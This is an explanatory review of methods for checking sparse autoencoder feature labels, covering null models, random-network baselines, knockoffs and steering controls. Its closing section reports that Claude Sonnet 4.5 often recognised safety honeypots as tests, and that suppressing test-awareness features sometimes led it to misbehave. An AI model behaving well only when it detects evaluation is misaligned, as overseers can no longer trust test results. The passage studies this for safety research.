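A paraphrase changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. A minimal pair is two texts with almost identical wording, only one of which contains the concept. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passed a minimal-pair test by activating on the misspelling "rihgt" in a program, where it is a bug, but not in walking directions, where it is only a typo.

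For reasoning, such a pair could use the two meanings of "since". The word introduces the premise of an inference in "Since the bridge is closed, the ferry must be running" and a starting time in "Since the bridge closed, the ferry has been running". A feature for the word "since" should respond to both sentences, while a feature for inference should respond more to the first. The second sentence is more clearly free of reasoning than Gemini's false positives are, and neither sentence is packed with cues.

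*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) finds that automatic feature labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. It uses similarity to find "close negatives", sentences that resemble a feature's activating sentences but don't activate it. Suppose a feature responds to bread recipes and is labelled "cooking". A soup recipe that doesn't activate the feature shows that the label is too broad, but a random sentence about football doesn't. Detecting a feature that activates on the wrong texts requires texts that lack the concept but still activate the feature, which close negatives can't provide.

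Researchers could combine paraphrases and minimal pairs by writing four versions of each passage, with and without the reasoning, and with and without the cue. They could then calculate two numbers:

effect of meaning = average with reasoning − average without reasoning

effect of wording = average with cue − average without cue

The invented "wait" detector averaged 8 with the cue and 1 without it, whether or not the text contained reasoning, so its effect of meaning is 0 and its effect of wording is 7. A second feature might average 10 on reasoning with the cue, 6 on reasoning without it, 4 on the cue alone and 0 on neither. Its effect of meaning is 6, the difference between its averages with reasoning (8) and without it (2). Its effect of wording is 4, the difference between its averages with the cue (7) and without it (3). This feature responds to both meaning and wording, so calling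 it either "genuine" or a "confound" would misdescribe it. The two effects measure how much it depends on each, and with enough passages researchers could attach a margin of error to both.

Scoring each text by its highest activation, as is usual, would undermine the comparison. Both sentences about the ferry begin with "Since the bridge", and if the feature peaks there, they get the same score even though they differ later. The comparison has to use activations from tokens after the sentences diverge.

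## Comparison with random networks and random features

A feature's score on any set of texts means little until researchers know what score a meaningless feature would get. They can measure this with a null model, a comparison system built so that it cannot contain the claimed concept or structure. If the null model scores as high as the real system, the score can't support the claim, because it would have been just as high if the claim were false.

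The best-known example comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to stand out by chance.

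*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT with all its weights replaced by random numbers. When the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that are too large to be chance but also appear in a random network. Ma and colleagues already corrected for multiple tests when they selected reasoning features, so the remaining concern is these harder cases.

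### Random labels for probes

Probes raised the same problem before SAEs came into use. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed by memorising the answers even if the activations don't represent the property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe could memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe has to memorise them word by word.

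| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network can learn almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

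An SAE learns its features without labels, but a researcher who searches 16,384 of them for the best fit to a label has similar freedom to find one that works.

A control can also be too unlike the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags can't be recovered from the activations. ELMo's activations identify the word, and the word determines the tag.

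A more informative control breaks only the relationship being tested and preserves the obvious alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of thought into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average ROC-AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

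A probe that reads a cue correlated with the property would also beat a control with random labels. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the activations encode the property itself, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it that way.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Researchers can also randomise the model rather than the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each one. The language model then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated the feature.

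For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random network's scores depend on each token having a consistent vector. The word "wait" enters the network as the same vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it even if the network has learned nothing.

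Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained networks from the random ones, which was how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average description score is not evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

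The same null model would suit the reasoning features. Researchers could randomise Gemma's weights, train an SAE on the result and repeat the contrastive selection. A random network can't reason, so any large d among its top features would have to come from the words and format of the texts.

### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare an SAE's dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations whose true features they knew. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the ReasonScore features.

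In the experiment, each activation was a sum of about 20 directions, with varying strengths, from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of four designs were trained on these activations, each with a dictionary of exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. A learned feature counted as a recovery only if it had a high cosine similarity with one of the original directions.

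When all the true features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of those features. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of activations, recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK, which limits the number for each activation separately, recovered 99.9%.

In a more realistic version, the most common feature could appear in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. This matters for safety work because the concepts of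 interest may be rare in the training text.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated and theirs were independent. But their test may be harder than the real task in one respect, because it has one active feature for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 14 in their main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test with correlated features, and TopK again recovered features best. On that test, a BatchTopK SAE explained 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest learned counterpart was only 0.49.

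### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built null models by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. An SAE has two halves. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder contains the features' directions. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
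- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so each feature responds to a random pattern. Only its activation threshold and its direction in the decoder are learned.

The main comparison looks bad for trained SAEs because the baselines scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Interpretability measures how accurately a language model makes predictions from the feature descriptions. Sparse probing tests how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as a language or a news topic. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

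The probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. The next table gives the full comparison for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The percentages, calculated from the published scores, are shares of the trained SAE's advantage over 0.5.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, best single feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
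| Fully trained | 85% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.659 (72%) | 0.728 (104%) |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.692 (87%) | 0.554 (25%) |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.638 (62%) | 0.641 (64%) |

Guessing would score 0.5 on probing. This is also a sensible floor for editing, because the editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second. One baseline for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Near-equal editing scores on that model therefore mean very little.

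Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to that starting value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A feature could therefore stay within the 0.8 limit and still be nearly 30 times as well aligned with a concept as a random direction.

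Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any feature could point exactly at a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is a good argument against exact recovery, but a feature can be useful for detecting or changing a concept without pointing exactly at it. They also tried a limit of 0.95, and the editing score fell only to 0.681, though even this limit allows a new component of 0.31.

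A random decoder is also the wrong null model for some of the measures. Interpretability and probing depend on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and in both decoder baselines the encoder was trained freely. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test for these measures, and the interpretability score does distinguish the frozen encoder from the trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Causal editing depends on the decoder's directions, and the fully frozen decoder lost three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage on it.

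Probing distinguishes the versions less well, partly because it picks the best of 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some features in such a large dictionary will match a concept by chance. Even the frozen encoder takes as input the activations of a trained model, which carry plenty of information about language and topic.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the metrics than against individual features. It undermines the inference that an SAE's features are the model's own because the SAE scores well, but it doesn't show that any particular label is wrong. One high-scoring baseline feature, for example, is described as responding to words for kindness and other good qualities in people, and that description may be accurate. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs.

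### Knockoffs

If the question is which of many features are associated with a label, researchers can build a null model for each one. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but is generated without using the labels. A single classifier then receives all the features and all the knockoffs, and the statistic for each feature is

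W = (size of the feature's weight) − (size of its knockoff's weight)

For a feature with no association of its own, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. Enkhbayar chose the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%. He took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia-70M and tested their association with positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The threshold for W was 0.158, and 129 features passed. Under the formula, at most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or below.

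Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of these features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not misses, and it can miss an informative feature when another feature carries the same information. The 10% limit on false discoveries is also uncertain, because he generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, whereas SAE activations are mostly zero with occasional large values.

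A feature for the word "terrible" would pass a knockoff test, since the word predicts negative reviews. Knockoffs can support the claim that a feature differs between two sets of texts after allowing for the other features tested, but they can't show that the feature represents sentiment.

### Training the SAE again

A label is also more credible if the same feature appears when researchers train another SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each SAE's features one to one with the reference's, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature had a consistent partner if both pairings gave it the same partner, and a close match if the encoder and decoder similarities were also both above 0.7. The table shows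 the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, consistent partner | BatchTopK, close match | ReLU, consistent partner | ReLU, close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction and several other scores were already close to the reference's, so good overall scores don't mean that two SAEs contain the same features. Even a feature's consistent partner can respond to something different. In one example with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, a feature for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. In an example above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

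Even the close matches may overstate reproducibility. In two of the three published examples, the paired features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random values. If they did, the features may match partly because they started in the same place.

Changing those starting values is a separate test. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) later found that the unstable features carry little predictive information and lie in small subspaces that recur across training runs. Different runs may therefore divide the same small region of activation space into different features. In that case, a label for the region could still apply after retraining, even though a label for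 a single feature would not.

If a feature doesn't reappear in other runs, that counts against the claim that the model itself has such a feature. Reappearing is much weaker evidence that the feature's label is correct, because a feature for the word "wait" could turn up in every run and still have the wrong label.

### A null model for one labelled feature

Most of these null models test an SAE or a whole set of features. For a single label such as "reasoning", researchers could start by shuffling the labels "reasoning" and "not reasoning" among the texts and recalculating d. This rules out chance, but a feature that detects only the word "wait" would also pass. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 reasoning texts and 5 of 100 web texts contained "wait", so the detector had a d of about 1.8, which shuffling would bring close to zero.

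A better version, suggested by the position control for probes, would shuffle the labels separately among texts with "wait" and texts without it. Of the 75 texts with the word, 70 would still have the label "reasoning" after every shuffle, so the detector's d would stay at 1.8. The detector would score no higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so it would fail the test.

Comparison with random directions tests whether the SAE has found anything that a random direction would not capture. Researchers would draw a direction at random, measure how strongly each token's activation points along it, and set a threshold so that the direction is active on the same share of tokens as the labelled feature. Matching this share matters because a text's score is its highest activation on any token, so a feature that is active more often has more chances to score high.

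The random directions also have to go through the same search as the labelled feature. If a researcher picked that feature from 16,384 candidates, the fair comparison is with the best of 16,384 random directions rather than an average one. The table shows how much this can matter, assuming the d values of the null features are normally distributed around zero.

| Null features | Standard deviation of d | Average of the top 100 | Largest |
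|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, 1,000 texts per group | 0.045 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Random directions, invented example | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Random directions, invented example | 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.20 |

Random directions could have a much wider spread than shuffled labels, because a trained model's activations differ between mathematics and web pages, and many directions will pick up some of that difference. If the random directions had a standard deviation of 0.3, the top 100 would average 0.85, which is within the range of 0.675 to 1.043 that Ma and colleagues found for their candidates. Researchers would have to measure the actual spread for each model and layer.

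None of this requires training another language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several such controls require no more than one pass through the model, and that 20 random repetitions are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Here, each repetition would search all 16,384 new directions. If the labelled feature beat the best direction in all 20 repetitions, its p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048.

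## Steering and ablation

Even if a feature beats every random baseline, its activations show only when it is active, not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the feature and see what the model does. Steering adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model writes:

new activations = x + γ × f_max × d

Here d is the feature's direction, f_max is its highest recorded activation on some reference text, and γ is the strength of the intervention. Ablation instead subtracts the feature's current contribution, f × d.

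Because researchers choose the edit, a hidden difference between two sets of texts can't explain the result. If the output changes by more than random sampling would produce, the edit caused the change. This doesn't explain why the edit had that effect, and a label such as "reasoning" is partly an explanation of the effect.

### How a "wait" detector can change reasoning

Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem using a feature that encodes only the word "wait". Steering it can make the model write "wait" more often. In the model's training text, that word often comes before a correction, so the model goes back over its last step and sometimes finds a mistake. An observer would see more backtracking, and perhaps better answers, and might conclude that the feature represents backtracking. But typing "wait" into the trace by hand could have the same effect.

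The feature in this example causes real backtracking, but only by triggering an ability the model already had, so it would be a mistake to infer that the feature represents backtracking. Researchers could test for this by preventing the model from writing "wait" and similar words during steering. If the model still backtracked, using phrases like "that can't be right", the feature would be doing more than promoting a word.

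### Steering the ReasonScore features

Galichin and colleagues selected 46 features with ReasonScore and then by hand, steered each one, and measured accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500. Accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point for 9 features, stayed about the same or fell by up to 2 points for 29, and fell by up to 4 points for the other 8. Amplifying a typical "reasoning feature" therefore didn't improve accuracy.

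They took the 9 best features, added one that made answers shorter, and tested all ten on three benchmarks at a steering strength of 2. The model answered each question four times, and they scored its most common answer. Their published results cover seven features. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond. Each cell gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the change in the average length of the reasoning.

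| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−10%) | −0.2 (−13%) | −3.5 (−15%) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+19%) | +2.2 (+5%) | +2.0 (+8%) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+13%) | +1.8 (+5%) | +4.0 (+5%) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+14%) | +0.8 (+21%) | +1.0 (+14%) |
| 25953 | +6.7 (+3%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +3.0 (+3%) |
| 46691 | +3.4 (+13%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +4.0 (+1%) |
| 61104 | +13.4 (−3%) | +1.8 (−8%) | +3.0 (−5%) |

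The abstract reports a 2.2% gain in performance and 20.5% longer traces, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced a 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 with traces about 5% longer, while feature 16778 produced a 0.8-point gain with traces 20.5% longer.

The MATH-500 gains are the least reliable because Galichin and colleagues used the same test to pick the features. If steering did nothing, and repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of one point, about 14 of the 46 features would gain at least half a point by chance. AIME and GPQA are fairer tests. On AIME, though, a single problem is worth 3.3 points. Compared with the unsteered model, the steered model solved one more problem with four of the features, two more with two others, and four more with feature 61104. Six of the seven features improved scores on all three tests, but every comparison uses the same unsteered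 run. If that run scored low by chance, all the features will look helpful.

Galichin and colleagues interpret feature 61104, which gave the largest gain on AIME, as representing uncertainty, meaning hesitation and doubt. Amplifying it shortened the model's traces on all three tests, which raises a question about that label, because a model with more doubt would be expected to write more.

They also had GPT-4o describe how the model's answers changed as they varied the steering strength from −4 to 4. GPT-4o gave most of the features descriptions such as "self-correction" or "exploration of multiple methods". But this model writes out its reasoning even without steering, so almost any change in its answers would be a change in reasoning. Having GPT-4o also describe the effects of random directions would show how often a meaningless edit gets such a label, but the main results include no random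 directions.

### Three features in Gemma-3-12B

Ma and colleagues steered the three features with the highest Cohen's d in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, also at a strength of 2. Without steering, this model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA. The table gives its scores with each feature steered.

| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

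Steering "yields minimal changes" according to the abstract, and "minimal changes or degradations" according to the main text. Neither phrase describes the GPQA results well, since steering with two of the features cut accuracy by about half or more. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so falls of 24 and 18 points are very unlikely to be due to chance. The AIME results are much less certain. The largest fall, from 8 of the 30 problems solved to 3, has a p-value of about 0.18 in a standard test that treats the two runs as independent.

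These results are compatible with those of Galichin and colleagues, who used different models and selected features differently. Ma and colleagues took the top three features without first checking whether steering them helped. Without that check, most of the 46 ReasonScore features would also have looked unhelpful.

A large fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a feature matters for reasoning, because any strong disturbance can make a model worse. The steered model's score of 13.6% on GPQA suggests a disturbance of this kind. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that reasoned badly but still picked an option should score near the 25% expected from guessing. The much lower score suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer, for example because it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

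The steering strength may have been too high for these features. Galichin and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 8 on their own model before choosing 2, whereas Ma and colleagues report results only for 0 and 2. On ordinary text, a feature reaches its maximum on very few tokens, but steering at a strength of 2 adds twice that maximum throughout the answer. That might do damage even with a true reasoning feature. The falls are therefore weak evidence both for and against the label, and Ma and colleagues themselves say that steering performance is not a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

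### Features that read and features that write

A feature can also detect a concept well and still be useless for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the text the model has read, from output features, which mainly affect the words it writes next. To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, using the weights that turn the model's final activations into word predictions. They then calculate two scores:

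- The **input score** is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list.
- The **output score** measures how much a strong push along the feature raises the probability of a listed token after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores were common in the first half of the network, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few features scored high on both. In the layers between, both scores tended to be low. Galichin and colleagues studied a layer in that range, about 60% of the way through a different model.

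One input feature is active on the word "primary". Steering it at low and medium strengths had no clear effect. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word were "primary". An output feature for "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair at the right strength, but only repetitions of "hair" at a higher one. A researcher who tried only the highest strength would have seen repeated words in both cases and missed the difference between the features.

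The "primary" example also complicates the test of banning the word "wait". Steering a feature that detects the word "wait" might make the model act as if the word were already there. The model could then reconsider its last step without writing "wait", so the ban would make no difference. Researchers should also insert the word into unsteered traces at the points where the steered model reconsiders. If this has the same effect as steering, there is no reason to label the feature as anything more than "wait".

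When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the average number of listed tokens in a 20-token continuation rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. This test is somewhat circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered answers for the presence of the concept, fluency and adherence to the instructions. Filtering the features raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2 times). The abstract reports gains of two to three times because it compares the filtered features with lower scores from the original AxBench study. In that study, asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07.

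### Why activation scores don't determine an intervention's effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a more general reason for this gap. Observing a model on natural text can reveal how its output responds to changes in its activations, but only in the directions in which the activations vary on that text. An intervention may push the activations in another direction, and two models that agree on every natural text can respond differently to that push.

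The following example extends one of theirs. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers that are always equal in natural text. The first might represent the word "wait" and the second an intention to reconsider. The table gives four possible rules for the model's output.

| Rule for the output | Output when both numbers are X | Effect of adding 1 to the first number |
|---|---|---|
| second | X | 0 |
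| first | X | +1 |
| 2 × first − second | X | +2 |
| 2 × second − first | X | −1 |

The four models produce identical data, and in all of them the first number predicts the output perfectly. But steering that number may raise the output, lower it or do nothing, depending on the model. No statistic calculated from natural text can distinguish these models, whether it is Cohen's d, a correlation or a probe's accuracy, and more text of the same kind wouldn't help.

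Exact equality is an extreme case, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that activations in general are so restricted. They compared groups of at most eleven prompts, whose differences can span at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering edit fell outside those dimensions. A much larger collection of text would span more dimensions. Even then, if a score is computed for one feature at a time, as Cohen's d is, the score for "wait" would include the effects of whatever usually accompanies it.

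Researchers who have access to the model's weights can avoid this problem by computing the gradient, which gives the change in output for a small change in each activation. They can then multiply the gradient by the planned edit to predict the edit's effect, which takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one from a linear probe fitted to predict the model's output, the log-probability of a particular answer, from a feature's activation. They used four models and eleven kinds of task, such as naming a country's capital or adding numbers.

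| Model | Gradient predicts the sign of an ablation's effect | Probe predicts the sign | Steering effect predicted by the gradient, as a share of the probe's (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

The probe's success rates are below the 50% expected from a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe reads only the last token of the prompt. If a feature is active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts that removing it will have zero effect, even when the effect is substantial. This happened for roughly a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models. Probes that read every position would avoid most of these errors, but they still overstated the effects overall.

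In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changes this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although this edit is only a quarter as large as the first. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches between rank and effect are. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the gradient identified the feature with the largest steering effect in 16, the activation-based method in 3 and the probe in 1.

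The gradient is reliable only for fairly small edits. When features were steered at one times their maximum activation, it nearly always predicted the right sign. At five times the maximum, its predictions were off by more than half the actual effect for most features. The reasoning experiments use a strength of 2, which lies between these values, and they involve thousands of generated tokens rather than a single answer. A gradient can help researchers choose which features to steer there, but they still have to run the intervention. It estimates only how much an edit changes a chosen output, so it doesn't show what a feature represents.

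### Directions that work for the wrong reason

An intervention on a direction can succeed even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023 for subspace patching, which takes the part of the activations along a chosen direction in one prompt's run and copies it into another prompt's run.

A direction can pass both an activation test and an intervention test even though the model doesn't use it to represent the concept. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0 in natural text. A researcher tests the direction that combines the two equally. This direction tracks the concept on natural text through the first number, so it passes the activation test. Copying the component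 along this direction from a text with the concept, (1, 0), into one without it, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes and the direction passes the intervention test too.

Researchers can detect this by splitting the direction into a part that varies in natural text and a part that doesn't, then patching each separately. In this example, neither patch changes the output, because nothing later in the model uses the first number and the second is 0 in both texts. If the model used the direction to represent the concept, patching the part that varies would be enough to change the output. As a related check, Guo and colleagues recommend reporting how much of an edit lies outside the range of observed activations.

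### Controls for an intervention

Comparisons with random directions of equal size would make the two sets of steering results on reasoning much easier to interpret. Suppose researchers added 20 random directions to Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, each as long as the edit for feature 1053. If GPQA accuracy fell to between 10% and 30%, the feature's 13.6% would be unremarkable. If accuracy stayed above 35% every time, the feature's direction would be unusually disruptive, though not necessarily because it is related to reasoning. Many random directions may have little effect because the model hardly uses them, so a second control should steer SAE features unrelated to reasoning, with edits of the same length.

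The controls have to go through the same selection as the features, as in comparisons of activations. Galichin and colleagues screened 46 features and kept the 9 best, so a fair comparison would require screening 46 random directions on MATH-500, keeping the 9 best, and testing those on AIME and GPQA. It would also require several unsteered runs to show how much the baseline varies.

Testing several steering strengths helps separate a specific effect from general damage. If a feature represents backtracking, the model should backtrack more at some range of strengths while still writing fluently. If the extra backtracking appears only once the text has begun to break down, the label has little support. The same runs should include tasks that don't involve the concept. A fall in accuracy on GPQA would be stronger evidence of a specific effect if the model could still recall simple facts and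 answer in the right format.

Some interventions, including those of Arad and colleagues, also replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Reconstruction loses information, so this disturbs the model even when the researcher changes no feature. The baseline should then be the model running on the unedited reconstruction. Galichin and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the direction to the original activations, as do Ma and colleagues.

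Benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of whether a label is right, because many different changes to a model can raise or lower it. A better experiment would test a prediction that follows from the label but not from its rivals. For a backtracking feature, researchers could put an arithmetic error into the last step of half of a set of partial solutions and count how often the model goes back to that step. Without steering, it might go back to 30% of the wrong steps and 10% of the right ones. If steering raises these figures to 60% and 40%, the model is backtracking more whether or not there is an error, which a feature for the word "wait" could also cause. If only the first figure rises to 60%, steering has made the model better at detecting errors, which is much harder to explain with a feature for a word.

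Ablation allows the opposite prediction, that the model will go back to fewer wrong steps without the feature. A drop would be good evidence that the model uses the feature, if removing other features of similar size didn't cause the same drop. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret because the model may use several features for the same concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features whose directions resemble that of a probe for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well, and suggests feature splitting as an explanation. If a concept is split this way, removing one of its features may change little, and researchers would have to remove the whole group before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

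## Feature claims in safety evaluations of released models

AI developers now use feature labels and steering to assess models before release. They report the results in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe how it behaved in tests. They use some of these results only to decide what to investigate next, and others as evidence about how safe the model is.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

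A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a harmful action on 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) concludes that the model's internal recognition of tests grew during training and influences some of its behaviour, even when the model doesn't mention it.

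Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer and ranked its features by how much their average activation grew between an early version of the model and the final one. Both versions read the same honeypot prompts, so differences in wording can't explain the growth on those prompts. The researchers picked four features from the lists of the ten largest increases and labelled them by hand, using the passages that activate them and the words they promote. The labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

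None of these labels mentions tests. Calling the features "evaluation awareness" is a further interpretation, and Anthropic introduces it cautiously, as something it had "some reason to suspect". The honeypots were fictional and machine-generated, so the features could have accurately detected those properties without the model concluding that it was being tested.

The main test was inhibition, which means steering in the opposite direction. Anthropic inhibited these four features, six others with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four directions calculated from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often, and inhibiting some of them made it misbehave.

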